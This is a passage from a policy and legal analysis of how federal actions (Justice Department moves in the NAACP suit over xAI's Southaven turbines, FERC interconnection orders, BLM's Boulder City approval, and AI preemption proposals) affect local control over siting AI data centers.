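3. Article II of the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the executive branch, so a private group cannot seek penalties on the government's behalf when the government objects.
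4. The government may therefore end the whole lawsuit, even if the NAACP wants to continue.

The department also said it wanted to end this particular suit because the data center supports xAI's Grok model, which the military uses, and cutting off the turbines would threaten national security. But its legal theory does not depend on national security. If the executive branch can dismiss a citizen suit whenever it objects, it could also dismiss one against a data center with no military customers.

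The argument looks weakest at its second step. Joining a lawsuit does not ordinarily let one plaintiff drop another's claims. As Coleman points out, Congress also gave the government a different way to block a citizen suit. The Act bars the suit if federal or state officials are already "diligently prosecuting" the violation in court, and neither EPA nor Mississippi had sued xAI. The government would have little need for that provision if it could end any suit by objecting.

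The department relied partly on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue companies that cheat the government. The government can step in and dismiss those suits, but Coleman notes that the False Claims Act expressly gives it this power and the Clean Air Act does not. People who sue under the False Claims Act also don't need to have been harmed themselves, whereas the NAACP has to show a concrete injury.

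According to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, no court had previously accepted the Justice Department's central argument, and the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it. In *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (Daly and Condon, 2026), UCLA law professor Ann Carlson said the department was claiming the power to dismiss a suit "on any ground and all grounds".

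Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19, 2026, that the government could join the case but could not dismiss it, because she found no plausible reading of the Clean Air Act that would let it do so. The government had already tried to appeal in September, and the appeals court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

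The Justice Department tried again on October 23, filing a claim against the NAACP in the same case and asking Brown to declare that the suit could not proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

A week later Brown rejected xAI's own attempt to end the case. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue, that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, and that citizen suits do not violate Article II, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling on mobile sources weakens xAI's main argument for operating without a permit. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* also reported that she found the plant had "likely violated" state rules. But Brown decided only whether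 the claims could proceed, so xAI can still contest whether it broke the law.

A citizen suit is most useful to neighbors in a case like Southaven, where the state has decided that no permit is necessary and EPA has not stepped in. If an appeals court adopted the Justice Department's theory, the federal government could protect a data center from such a suit without changing any air rule. The theory could also apply to citizen suits under other environmental statutes, according to *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

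The suit survives for now, but it is a slow remedy. By the NAACP's account, 27 turbines were in place by December 2025, and ten months passed before the judge ruled that its claims could proceed. Neighbors may breathe the exhaust for years before a citizen suit reaches judgment, whereas a county board can refuse a rezoning before construction begins.

### Faster connections to the grid

The federal government has also tried to shorten the grid connection delays that make on-site turbines attractive. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while state utility commissions regulate sales to customers. Because data centers are customers, states have traditionally overseen their connection to the grid. But a 300-megawatt data center can affect the transmission network across several states, which gives FERC a reason to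 get involved.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider federal rules for connecting loads (anything that draws power) above 20 megawatts directly to the transmission system. The proposal was meant to give data centers a standard, faster process. It raised a question about state authority because it would have moved part of a traditionally state decision to the federal government.

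FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with "show cause" orders to the regional grid operators, which run the transmission network and electricity markets in much of the country. It found that their rules for large loads appeared inadequate for data centers, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). The orders require the operators to defend their current rules or propose better ones. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce them.

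The Department of Energy (2026) applauded the decision, though Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that it was less than the administration had wanted. FERC left the grid operators to write the first draft of the new rules.

PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a large part of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, planned to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. A 300-megawatt campus without its own new supply might have had to cut its power use when electricity ran short. FERC was under pressure to move quickly. In October, however, it rejected most of the plan because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

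By mid-November the grid operators had filed new proposals. PJM proposed studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible power use, rules for customers that bring their own supply, and clearer costs. FERC had not yet settled the final rules.

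A data center's ability to reduce its demand on the few hottest or coldest days of the year may matter most. This flexibility strains the grid less, so a utility may not need to build as much before connecting the data center. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, predicts that customers who arrive ready to do this will get power faster. But an operator with billions of dollars of chips wants them running all the time.

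A one-year review would help the 300-megawatt campus, but the campus might not open any sooner, because the local approvals could still take more than three years. The utility would also have to build any substation or line the review required. Faster grid connections would therefore help most where local approvals are quick or the developer already has them.

Under all of these proposals, state commissions still approve the retail rates and terms on which a utility serves a data center. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* describes a growing number of special tariffs for large loads as states take a more active role. A tariff is a utility's published set of prices and conditions. It could require a data center to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, which protects other customers if the data center closes early. A county cannot write such a tariff, so residents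 who worry about their electricity bills may have more influence at the state commission than at a zoning hearing.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump has responded to concern about electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need and to pay the full cost of that energy and the infrastructure that supplies it. According to EPA, the administration expanded the pledge to utilities, developers and states in July 2026. Before the July event, Rowe (2026) reported in *WATCH LIVE* that Trump was likely to announce signatures from 23 governors.

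The pledge is voluntary and does not appear to bind anyone by itself. EPA's description of it mentions no penalty for a company that breaks it and no agency to enforce it. A governor's signature does not change a utility's rates either, because the state commission has to approve those. The pledge becomes enforceable when someone writes it into a tariff or a contract. The grid-cost provisions of the December 2026 permitting law may also make part of it enforceable.

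A company could keep the pledge and still upset its neighbors, because the easiest way to guarantee that other customers do not pay for a data center's power may be to build a gas plant next to it. People nearby would avoid the higher bills but have to live near the turbines. If a developer cites the pledge at a rezoning hearing, the county board would do well to ask which of the pledge's three verbs describes the developer's plan.

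## Data centers on federal land

A developer building on private land often needs the county board's approval, even if it gets its air permit or grid connection quickly. On federal land, the main approval is a lease or similar grant from a federal agency. Using federal land is therefore the most direct way for the federal government to get a data center built where the county would refuse it.

Building on federal land lets a developer avoid a possible county veto but exposes the project to a possible federal one. A campus on dry private farmland may avoid NEPA altogether, but granting the use of federal land is a federal decision, so the agency normally has to review the environmental effects first. The first data center approved on ordinary public land ran into trouble at the federal stage.

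### Which state and local rules still apply

The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress the power to make "all needful Rules and Regulations" for federal property. Congress has delegated much of that power to agencies. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, grants rights-of-way, which are permissions to use public land for a particular purpose. The armed forces can lease out land they don't currently need, and the Energy Department can lease parts of its old nuclear sites. Executive Order 14318 directed the Interior, Defense and Energy departments to make land available for data centers.

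The Supreme Court read the Constitution's Property Clause broadly in *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976). New Mexico's livestock board had rounded up 19 wild burros on federal land and sold them at auction, although a federal law protected them. The Court sided unanimously with the federal government. A state keeps its authority over federal land inside its borders, but federal law about that land overrides conflicting state law.

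*California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987) is more useful to a county. A company had federal approval to mine limestone in a national forest, and California said the company also needed a state permit. The Court ruled 5-4 that California could require one. The majority distinguished between land-use planning, which determines how land is used, and environmental regulation, which limits the damage from the use the landowner has chosen. It assumed, without deciding, that federal law displaced state land-use planning in the forest, but it let the state try to regulate the mine's environmental effects.

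Under that distinction, a county probably cannot enforce a ban on data centers against a project that BLM has approved, but it has a better chance of enforcing a limit on generator noise. Some rules are harder to classify. The Court acknowledged that an environmental rule could be severe enough to make a use commercially impractical, and a noise limit that no data center could meet would closely resemble a ban.

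The 1976 statute under which BLM grants rights-of-way requires each grant to comply with state environmental and siting standards for similar projects if those are stricter than the federal ones. If a state legislature set strict standards for all data centers, those standards might therefore apply on BLM land too. The provision refers to state standards, so it may not cover a town's own ordinance.

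Military bases can be harder for a state to regulate. States long ago ceded jurisdiction over some of them to the federal government, and state laws passed since then generally do not apply there unless Congress allows it.

### Boulder City, Nevada

In 2023 BLM approved a solar farm with battery storage on 88.5 acres of public land near Boulder City, a desert town near Las Vegas. The developer, Townsite Solar 2, belongs to a Houston hedge fund manager. The company took no action on the project for about two years, according to the Center for Biological Diversity (2026), an environmental group. In November 2025 it asked BLM for permission to build a data center there instead.

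Townsite was also publicly seeking a lease on city-owned land for a data center. By June 2026 residents knew that the company had applied to build on adjacent federal land if the council turned it down, as Las Vegas Weekly reported in *Boulder City residents rally against data center*. Opponents were collecting signatures for a ballot question that would require voter approval of any future data center in the city.

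BLM approved the data center that same month, and its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cites Executive Order 14318. The company then withdrew its application to the city, as Solis (2026) reported in *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land*. The council could no longer reject the project or approve it on its own terms. Officials put the lost revenue at $2.3 million a year, according to Boulder City Review's *City to appeal BLM's data center plan*. One speaker told the council that the developer "had a gun to our head at all times".

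BLM took no public comment and prepared no environmental assessment of the data center. Instead, it used a "determination of NEPA adequacy", a checklist for cases where an earlier review already covers a new decision. BLM relied on the 2023 assessment of the solar farm, concluding that the two projects were substantially the same.

The plan for the Boulder City data center called for four buildings totaling 300,000 square feet, according to The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026). Its capacity would be 167 megawatts, more than three times the city's peak electricity demand. Unlike a solar farm, a data center takes power from the grid rather than supplying it.

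The city council voted unanimously in July to appeal. Rep. Dina Titus, the Democrat who represents the city in Congress, had already written to BLM on July 8 to demand public consultation on data centers on public lands (Titus, 2026). She later wrote to Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, who chaired the board that approves state tax breaks. She asked him to hold off on data center abatements for projects on BLM land until the legislature could reconsider them.

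*Governor Lombardo Responds to Rep. Titus' Letter on Boulder City Data Center* (Galang, 2026) reports that Lombardo's August reply clarified, among other issues, the treatment of a renewable energy abatement the state had approved for Townsite's solar project. Lombardo said the abatement could not transfer to the data center. That ruled out one tax break for the company, but Titus had asked for a halt to a different kind.

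The city and two environmental groups, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club, appealed the approval to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the Interior Department. The department was therefore reviewing its own decision. On September 1 the board stayed the approval, which stopped construction while it considered the appeals. Judge David Gunter wrote that BLM had never analyzed the environmental harms of a data center in any document, according to Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*.

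The law firm Beatty Wozniak notes in *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) that the solar farm would have taken 12 months to build and the data center 18. BLM described both as taking "12 to 18 months", which hid a 50% increase in construction time.

The judge also had to weigh the harm of delaying construction against the harm of allowing it. Townsite said a stay would damage the project's standing in the market and pressure the company to abandon it. The board treated this as a temporary financial loss and found that the harm to the land would probably be permanent (Solis, 2026, *Judge halts data center construction on public land*).

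National AI policy did not change the outcome either. Gunter accepted that data center infrastructure matters to the country, but nobody had shown that this data center was important to the national buildout or that losing it would be a major setback. He concluded that the public interest in timely construction did not outweigh the benefits of "a thorough and open consideration" of the environmental effects, KISU (2026) reported. That reasoning could help opponents of other data centers, because few are individually essential to the country.

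In October the board threw out BLM's approval, according to *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026). The city won on procedural grounds, which did not end the project. In December, *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (KSBY, 2026) still described it as a disputed proposal that could set a precedent.

BLM could now study the data center properly and approve it again. After the stay, Ethan Blevins, a lawyer at the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, told the Boulder City Review that the bureau could supplement its assessment, hold another comment period and go ahead "regardless of local opposition". He is probably right about the law, since NEPA does not forbid an agency to cause harm. A new review might also be easier to complete. Beatty Wozniak notes that Interior's February 2026 rules let applicants prepare more of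 the environmental documents themselves, and Geman reported that the permitting act Trump signed on December 3 limits the scope and length of NEPA reviews.

But a second approval would take time, and opponents could appeal that one too. The firm advises developers on federal land to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal. Townsite had told the board that even a pause might push it to give up, so a city that cannot refuse a project may still be able to hold out until the investors give up.

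In November, nearly 71% of Boulder City voters rejected data centers on about 14,000 acres of city-owned land in the Eldorado Valley. Supporters of the ballot question had argued that the city would need the money as its solar leases expired. The vote did not cover this site and does not bind BLM. It may make federal land more attractive, because a developer who wants to build in the area now has little reason to start with the city.

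### What a bypassed town still controls

A town that loses its vote keeps several smaller powers. Boulder City shows how far each one goes.

The city attorney said local zoning could still regulate noise, design and setbacks on the federal parcel, according to The Nevada Independent's *Expletives, fear and anger*. This fits *Granite Rock* fairly well, because these rules could make the project quieter or more expensive but would not block it. Heath places the parcel inside the city limits, while Solis places it about three miles west of them. If it is outside, Clark County's zoning would apply instead of the city's.

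Boulder City runs its own electric utility, but the utility's refusal to serve the data center would matter only if the project needed the city's wires. The developer planned to buy power on the open market and keep diesel or gas generators for emergencies. A federal site with its own gas plant would not need the city's wires.

Refusing to supply water would give local governments little leverage over Townsite, even in a desert, because the project planned a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates its water and complies with the regional ban on evaporative cooling. If the data center used as much water as a typical one in Virginia, about 6.7 million gallons a year, about three 6,000-gallon tanker trucks a day could supply it. The trucks would be a nuisance for the developer and other drivers, but they would cost little compared with the servers. A refusal would be much more serious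 for a campus that cools by evaporation.

A local government can set weight limits on its own roads and require permits to connect a driveway to them. The Boulder City site is near the junction of an interstate and a US highway, neither of which the city controls. These rules would have more effect on a remote site at the end of a county road.

Hoplamazian reported that the city would have to provide emergency services and some utilities even though the site is on public land. Emergency services would cost the city money and give it little bargaining power, because it could ask for a new fire engine but could hardly threaten to withhold fire protection. Large military and nuclear sites often have their own fire departments, so a developer there may not need the town's.

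Federal land is exempt from local property tax, but a state can usually let local governments tax a private company's lease and equipment there. Most of a data center's value is in its equipment, so refusing a tax abatement could be expensive for the developer and could lead it to choose a rival site with a better offer. In most cases, though, the state legislature decides which tax breaks exist, and a town controls only its own share of the tax.

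None of these powers alone seems able to stop a well-funded developer. The appeal hindered the project more than all of them did, and it depended on a federal environmental law and on BLM's poor paperwork. The city had standing to complain partly because BLM never consulted it. A more careful agency would have asked for the city's views, recorded them and still approved the project.

Bypassing a town can also harden its position. Boulder City was still working out its policy on data centers when BLM acted. Lisa LaPlante, the city's spokeswoman, told Hoplamazian that residents had since become more outspoken against data centers and that local officials were preparing their own rules.

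### Energy Department and military sites

The Boulder City case is small compared with the federal program. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a nuclear history and large areas closed to the public. Some also have high-capacity transmission lines, because enriching uranium took enormous amounts of electricity.

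Paducah has the most ambitious plan of the four. In summer 2026 the administration announced a $100 billion project to turn the closed uranium enrichment plant there into an AI campus. The partners include the power company NextEra Energy, the investment firm Brookfield Asset Management and regional utilities. They plan a 2-gigawatt gas plant and 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage, which would not add to the site's generating capacity because batteries only store power. Officials say the gas plant will send surplus power to the local grid, so the data center may use less than 2 gigawatts.

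The armed forces are also offering land. In October 2025 the Air Force invited developers to propose data centers on about 3,100 acres across five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. Developers would rent land inside or next to the base fence, and would own and run the data centers. Five projects that each met the order's 100-megawatt minimum would need at least 500 megawatts in total.

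The table also includes the Pike County complex in Ohio, one of the two data centers in the FAST-41 program.

| Site | Capacity counted | Stage | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pike County, Ohio | 10 GW | In federal permitting since June 2026 | In stages, if built |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Up to 2 GW | Partners and financing plan announced | Department's original goal for its sites was the end of 2027 |
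| Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River | None | Candidate sites since July 2025 | Same goal |
| Five Air Force bases | At least 0.5 GW | On offer since October 2025 | Depends on the leases |
| Boulder City, Nevada | 0.167 GW | Approval thrown out in October 2026 | None without a new approval |

The 2027 goal was always optimistic because a gas plant alone usually takes several years to plan and build, and old enrichment sites can need demolition and cleanup first.

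### How much could federal land carry by 2030?

The sites in the table total about 12.7 gigawatts. Forecasts of how much data center capacity the United States will add by 2030 differ widely, partly because developers often propose the same project in several places. If the country adds 50 to 100 gigawatts, federal land could host 13% to 25% of it. That assumes every project in the table opens in full and on time, which is very unlikely.

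A more cautious estimate might count a quarter of the Ohio complex, half of Paducah, the minimum for the Air Force bases and nothing for Boulder City. That comes to 4 gigawatts, or 4% to 8% of the new capacity. The estimate depends mostly on Ohio, where each additional gigawatt by 2030 would add one or two percentage points. Including Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River could raise the estimate. However, it treats all the Ohio capacity it includes as federal, although some of the land is private.

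Federal land is also not where many developers want to build. BLM manages about 245 million acres, primarily in 12 western states. The federal government manages around 80% of Nevada, so a developer refused by a Nevada town may well find public land nearby. The developer of the 300-megawatt campus in Virginia does not have that option unless a nearby military base has land to lease.

Even 4 gigawatts would overstate how much capacity federal land lets developers build over local objections, because some places near these sites may welcome the investment. Paducah and Pike County both lost large employers when their enrichment plants closed. Boulder City is the clearest case in the table of a developer using federal land to get around a local decision, and its 167 megawatts would be at most about 0.3% of the new capacity.

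## Whether Washington can override local zoning

Federal land could host only a small share of new data centers, so most developers will still need approval from a county or town. The federal government could remove that need only by overriding local zoning on private land. The president cannot do this alone, but Congress probably could.

### What the president can do alone

An executive order can override a county ordinance only if the Constitution, a federal law or a treaty gives the president the power to do so. Those are the only sources of law that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause places above state and local law.

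A presidential order to rezone land for a data center would probably fail in court without authorization from Congress. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the zoning question because it involved a presidential order to state courts. President George W. Bush had directed them to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners, to comply with a ruling by the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

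A federal agency can override local law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it that power. No agency has general authority over where a company builds a data center on private land. FERC's authority over grid connections does not extend to the data center's site.

### What Congress could do

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and that power can extend to zoning even though zoning is traditionally a local matter. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required coal companies to restore the land they had mined, rejecting the argument that the law invaded the states' control over land use. A data center that sells computing to customers in 50 states is at least as much a part of interstate commerce as a Virginia coal mine.

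The main constitutional limit is the rule against commandeering. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not order states or counties to pass, repeal or enforce laws. In the leading modern case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting because it dictated what a state legislature could do. The Court also explained that to preempt state law, a federal statute must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private actors rather than the states.

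The validity of a federal data center law would therefore depend largely on how Congress designed it. If the law ordered county boards to approve every rezoning application, it would be commandeering them. If it instead gave developers a right to build wherever they met federal standards, it would probably be valid. The county could not enforce its ordinance against those developers, but the board would not be required to act.

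Congress may also require state officials to consider a policy without requiring them to adopt it. The Supreme Court allowed this for utility regulators in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). The House has overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to absorb the cost of the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). A similar zoning law might require county boards to consider a project's national benefits, but the boards could still reject the project.

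Courts would also expect Congress to be explicit. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), a wetlands case, the Supreme Court said Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly shift power over private land from the states to the federal government. A general ban on state AI laws might therefore not affect local zoning unless the statute mentioned it. Congress could also use its commerce power to pause data center construction nationwide, as supporters of a moratorium want.

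### The preemption proposals so far

The broadest proposal came before the July 2025 order. On May 22, 2025, the House passed its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulated AI models or systems. The moratorium never used the phrase "data center", but Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* argues that it would have covered them. The group, the advocacy arm of a liberal think tank, has two main textual arguments:

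- The bill defined an AI system to include any "hardware" that operates using AI, which could describe the chips in a data center and perhaps the building around them.
- It spared laws that streamline permitting and zoning to help people adopt AI. The group thinks those words make sense only if the moratorium covered physical construction.

The National Conference of State Legislatures read the bill similarly and warned the House that the moratorium would jeopardize local zoning decisions.

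The argument about hardware is stronger for the chips than for the farmland. The argument about zoning is suggestive, but the same clause included "licensing" and "routing", which might just as easily refer to self-driving trucks. The bill also exempted generally applicable laws, so a county could probably have rejected the 300-megawatt campus under its rules for any industrial building. A county moratorium aimed only at AI data centers would have been much easier to challenge.

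*Sackett* might have helped the county defend that moratorium in court. But the think tank also noted that private companies, as well as the federal government, could have sued to enforce the House bill. A rural county with one part-time attorney might well have given up its moratorium rather than pay to litigate the meaning of "hardware."

The Senate removed the provision in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to add similar language to the annual defense bill, according to Food & Water Watch's *Trump's Latest Attack on Communities Facing Data Centers* (2025).

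President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also asks two White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

The advisers' draft may not propose preempting state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". An earlier draft of the order lacked this exception, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's summary, *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions*. Before the signing, David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI, promised that preemption "would not force communities to host data centers they don't want".

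The exception is narrower than his promise. The Center for American Progress's *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* points out that it applies only to the legislation the advisers recommend. The sections on lawsuits and federal grants have no exception for data centers.

This gap seems fairly small for counties at present. The order is about "State AI laws", and its examples are laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or make companies disclose information. A vote against rezoning a farm is hard to describe as either. Even Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers, told its supporters that the order does not outlaw local moratoriums. A statewide pause aimed at AI data centers would be an easier target for the task force.

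The phrase "generally applicable permitting reforms", which the order does not define, may matter more. Suppose Congress required every local government to decide on any large construction project within 150 days, whether a warehouse, a hospital or a data center. The administration could support that law without breaking its own rule, even if data center developers had asked for it.

The draft law became a short list of recommendations to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework*. The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but not state zoning laws or state authority over "the placement of AI infrastructure". It also asks for faster federal permitting so that AI developers can build or buy on-site power.

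This exception protects state power, so a county benefits only if its state lets it control zoning. The framework would protect both West Virginia's law overriding county zoning and Florida's law preserving it.

The word "placement" also leaves some doubt about rules on how a data center operates, such as limits on noise or water use. Many of these rules would survive anyway, because the framework exempts generally applicable laws. The framework would also bar states from regulating AI development. If a state banned data centers above 500 megawatts to slow the training of large models, it would defend the ban as zoning, but the Justice Department would treat it as AI regulation. A county that refused the same data center because of noise and lost farmland would face much less legal risk.

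On June 4, 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would bar states and their subdivisions from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Its definition of a model, the set of numerical values that training produces, does not mention hardware. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it and would not affect laws of general applicability.

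Under the draft, an ordinary zoning ordinance would probably survive because it regulates land rather than training, so a county could probably still keep a data center out. An ordinance that allowed data centers but prohibited companies from training large models in them probably would not survive. The county would therefore have much less say over what a company did inside the building, which matters to residents who object to AI more than to buildings.

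Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the bill before formally introducing it, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Preemption would also be hard to pass in the Senate, where the Center for American Progress expects a revived moratorium to fall outside the budget process and need 60 votes. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on AI legislation.

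As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have withdrawn its exception for zoning. Even Rep. Baumgartner's bill to shield data center permits from lawsuits covers only federal approvals, according to Congress.wiki's *Protect American AI Act of 2026* (2026), so it would not affect the county's zoning vote.

Some people in the industry expect Congress to go further eventually. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Law report relayed by Bracewell (2026), experts said the federal government could try to preempt local bans, as it has with gas pipelines and long-distance power lines. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell said data centers were too important for the country not to build. The country probably will build them, but it can do so without overruling every county that refuses one. Preemption becomes much more likely if developers start to run out of counties that will accept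 data centers.

### Money, emergencies and lawsuits

Without a preemption law, the administration still has ways to put pressure on states and counties.

Congress can attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition was clear, it was related to road safety, and a state could afford to refuse. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court rejected a threat to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding, calling the threat "a gun to the head". That funding made up more than 10% of an average state's budget.

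Executive Order 14365 uses a smaller threat, directing the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for some of the money in the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. Agencies normally need authority from Congress to add such conditions, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes legal uncertainty about the broadband program.

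These conditions target states but could affect counties indirectly. Suppose an agency told a state that it would lose $100 million in grants because its counties kept refusing data centers. The legislature could try to keep the money by preempting the counties, which had less to lose. A court might well strike down the condition, but the legislature might act before the court ruled.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the government secure goods for national defense. On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under it, on coal, oil, natural gas, the electric grid and large energy projects. People who follow permitting noticed the one on large energy projects because it lists "site acquisition and preparation" and "permitting" among the resources essential to national defense.

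The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) does not support bypassing a local zoning board. It mentions neither data centers nor zoning, and it relies on section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make purchases and provide financial support. The Energy Department could perhaps help a company pay for the studies it needs for a permit application, but it could not issue the county's permit.

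Trump also waived several statutory requirements, but the waiver is narrow. According to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026), it removes steps such as notice to Congress and a waiting period before the department provides money. It does not remove requirements in other laws, and the determinations came with no new funding. ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* reports that they named no projects, budgets or timelines. The Act's core powers were also due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them.

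The determinations could still help a data center with its power supply. The grid determination covers transformers, substations and transmission lines (Federal Register, 2026). If the county approved the 300-megawatt campus, a federal loan to a transformer factory might shorten the campus's wait for transformers.

**Emergency powers.** Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declaration lets the president use only the emergency powers that Congress has already written into other statutes. One of these, which Trump used for the border wall in his first term, lets the military build projects that Congress has not specifically approved. But those projects have to support the use of the armed forces, which would be hard to show for a data center that rents servers to chatbot companies.

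None of the well-known emergency statutes gives the president a general power to suspend zoning. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, which credits the advocacy group Public Citizen with the idea, still urges Congress to state that the president cannot use emergency powers to override zoning or permitting laws for data centers. Such a law could help even after *Youngstown*, because a lawsuit over an emergency order could take a year or more, and a developer could build a lot in that time if no judge paused the order.

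The Justice Department can also ask a court to strike down a local law. On March 31, 2026, it sued a New Jersey township over a 2022 ordinance that banned natural gas infrastructure in new buildings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Sues New Jersey Town Over Natural Gas Ban* (2026). The department claimed that the ordinance conflicted with an executive order on state energy laws and that federal law preempted it.

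Only the second claim could win the case by itself, since a township does not have to follow an executive order. That claim is serious because a federal appeals court held that a 1975 law on the energy use of appliances preempted a similar ban in Berkeley, California. Whatever the merits, some townships with small legal budgets would rather repeal an ordinance than defend it against the federal government.

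The Justice Department would have a harder time suing a county that refused a data center, because it has no comparable federal statute. It could argue that the refusal unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, one of the grounds Executive Order 14365 suggests for challenging state AI laws. But courts mainly use that doctrine against laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the cost fell on out-of-state farmers. A county that turns away every large data center, whoever owns it, does not obviously discriminate against anyone.

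### Three models from other industries

Congress has already limited state or local control over three other kinds of infrastructure. The laws differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

| Model | Who decides | What a county would keep | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell towers | The local government, within federal limits | Its hearing, its vote and its power to refuse for good reasons | Long delays, unexplained refusals and total bans |
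| Gas pipelines | A federal agency | The right to comment and to challenge the decision in court | Its veto |
| Power lines | The state first, then a federal agency in some cases | The first decision, if Congress gave it the state's role | The final decision |

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 leaves zoning of cell towers to local governments but limits how they use that power. They must decide on an application within a reasonable time, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has generally set at 150 days for a new tower. They must put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. They may not favor one phone company over a similar one, refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal standards, or effectively prohibit wireless service. A company that thinks a refusal breaks these rules can sue.

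Cities have argued that the FCC's version of these limits commandeers them. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2020 because the 1996 law gives private companies a federal right, which is similar to the reasoning in *Murphy*.

Rodgers Consulting put rezoning in Maryland at 12 to 24 months, so a 150-day limit would save the developer of the 300-megawatt campus 7 to 19 months. A county could not get around the limit with a long moratorium if Congress copied the FCC's view that the clock keeps running during one.

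The evidence requirement would matter even more. A Virginia board would have to point to evidence in the record, such as a noise study, instead of relying on judges' usual deference. A board with a good noise study could still deny a rezoning, but the vote would be more like a special-use permit hearing in North Carolina.

The federal rule against prohibiting wireless service fits data centers badly. A town that bans cell towers can leave its residents without a signal because towers must be near customers, but residents of a town without a data center can still use AI because the servers may be 500 miles away. Congress could instead forbid counties to ban data centers outright, but it would need a different justification, such as the national supply of compute.

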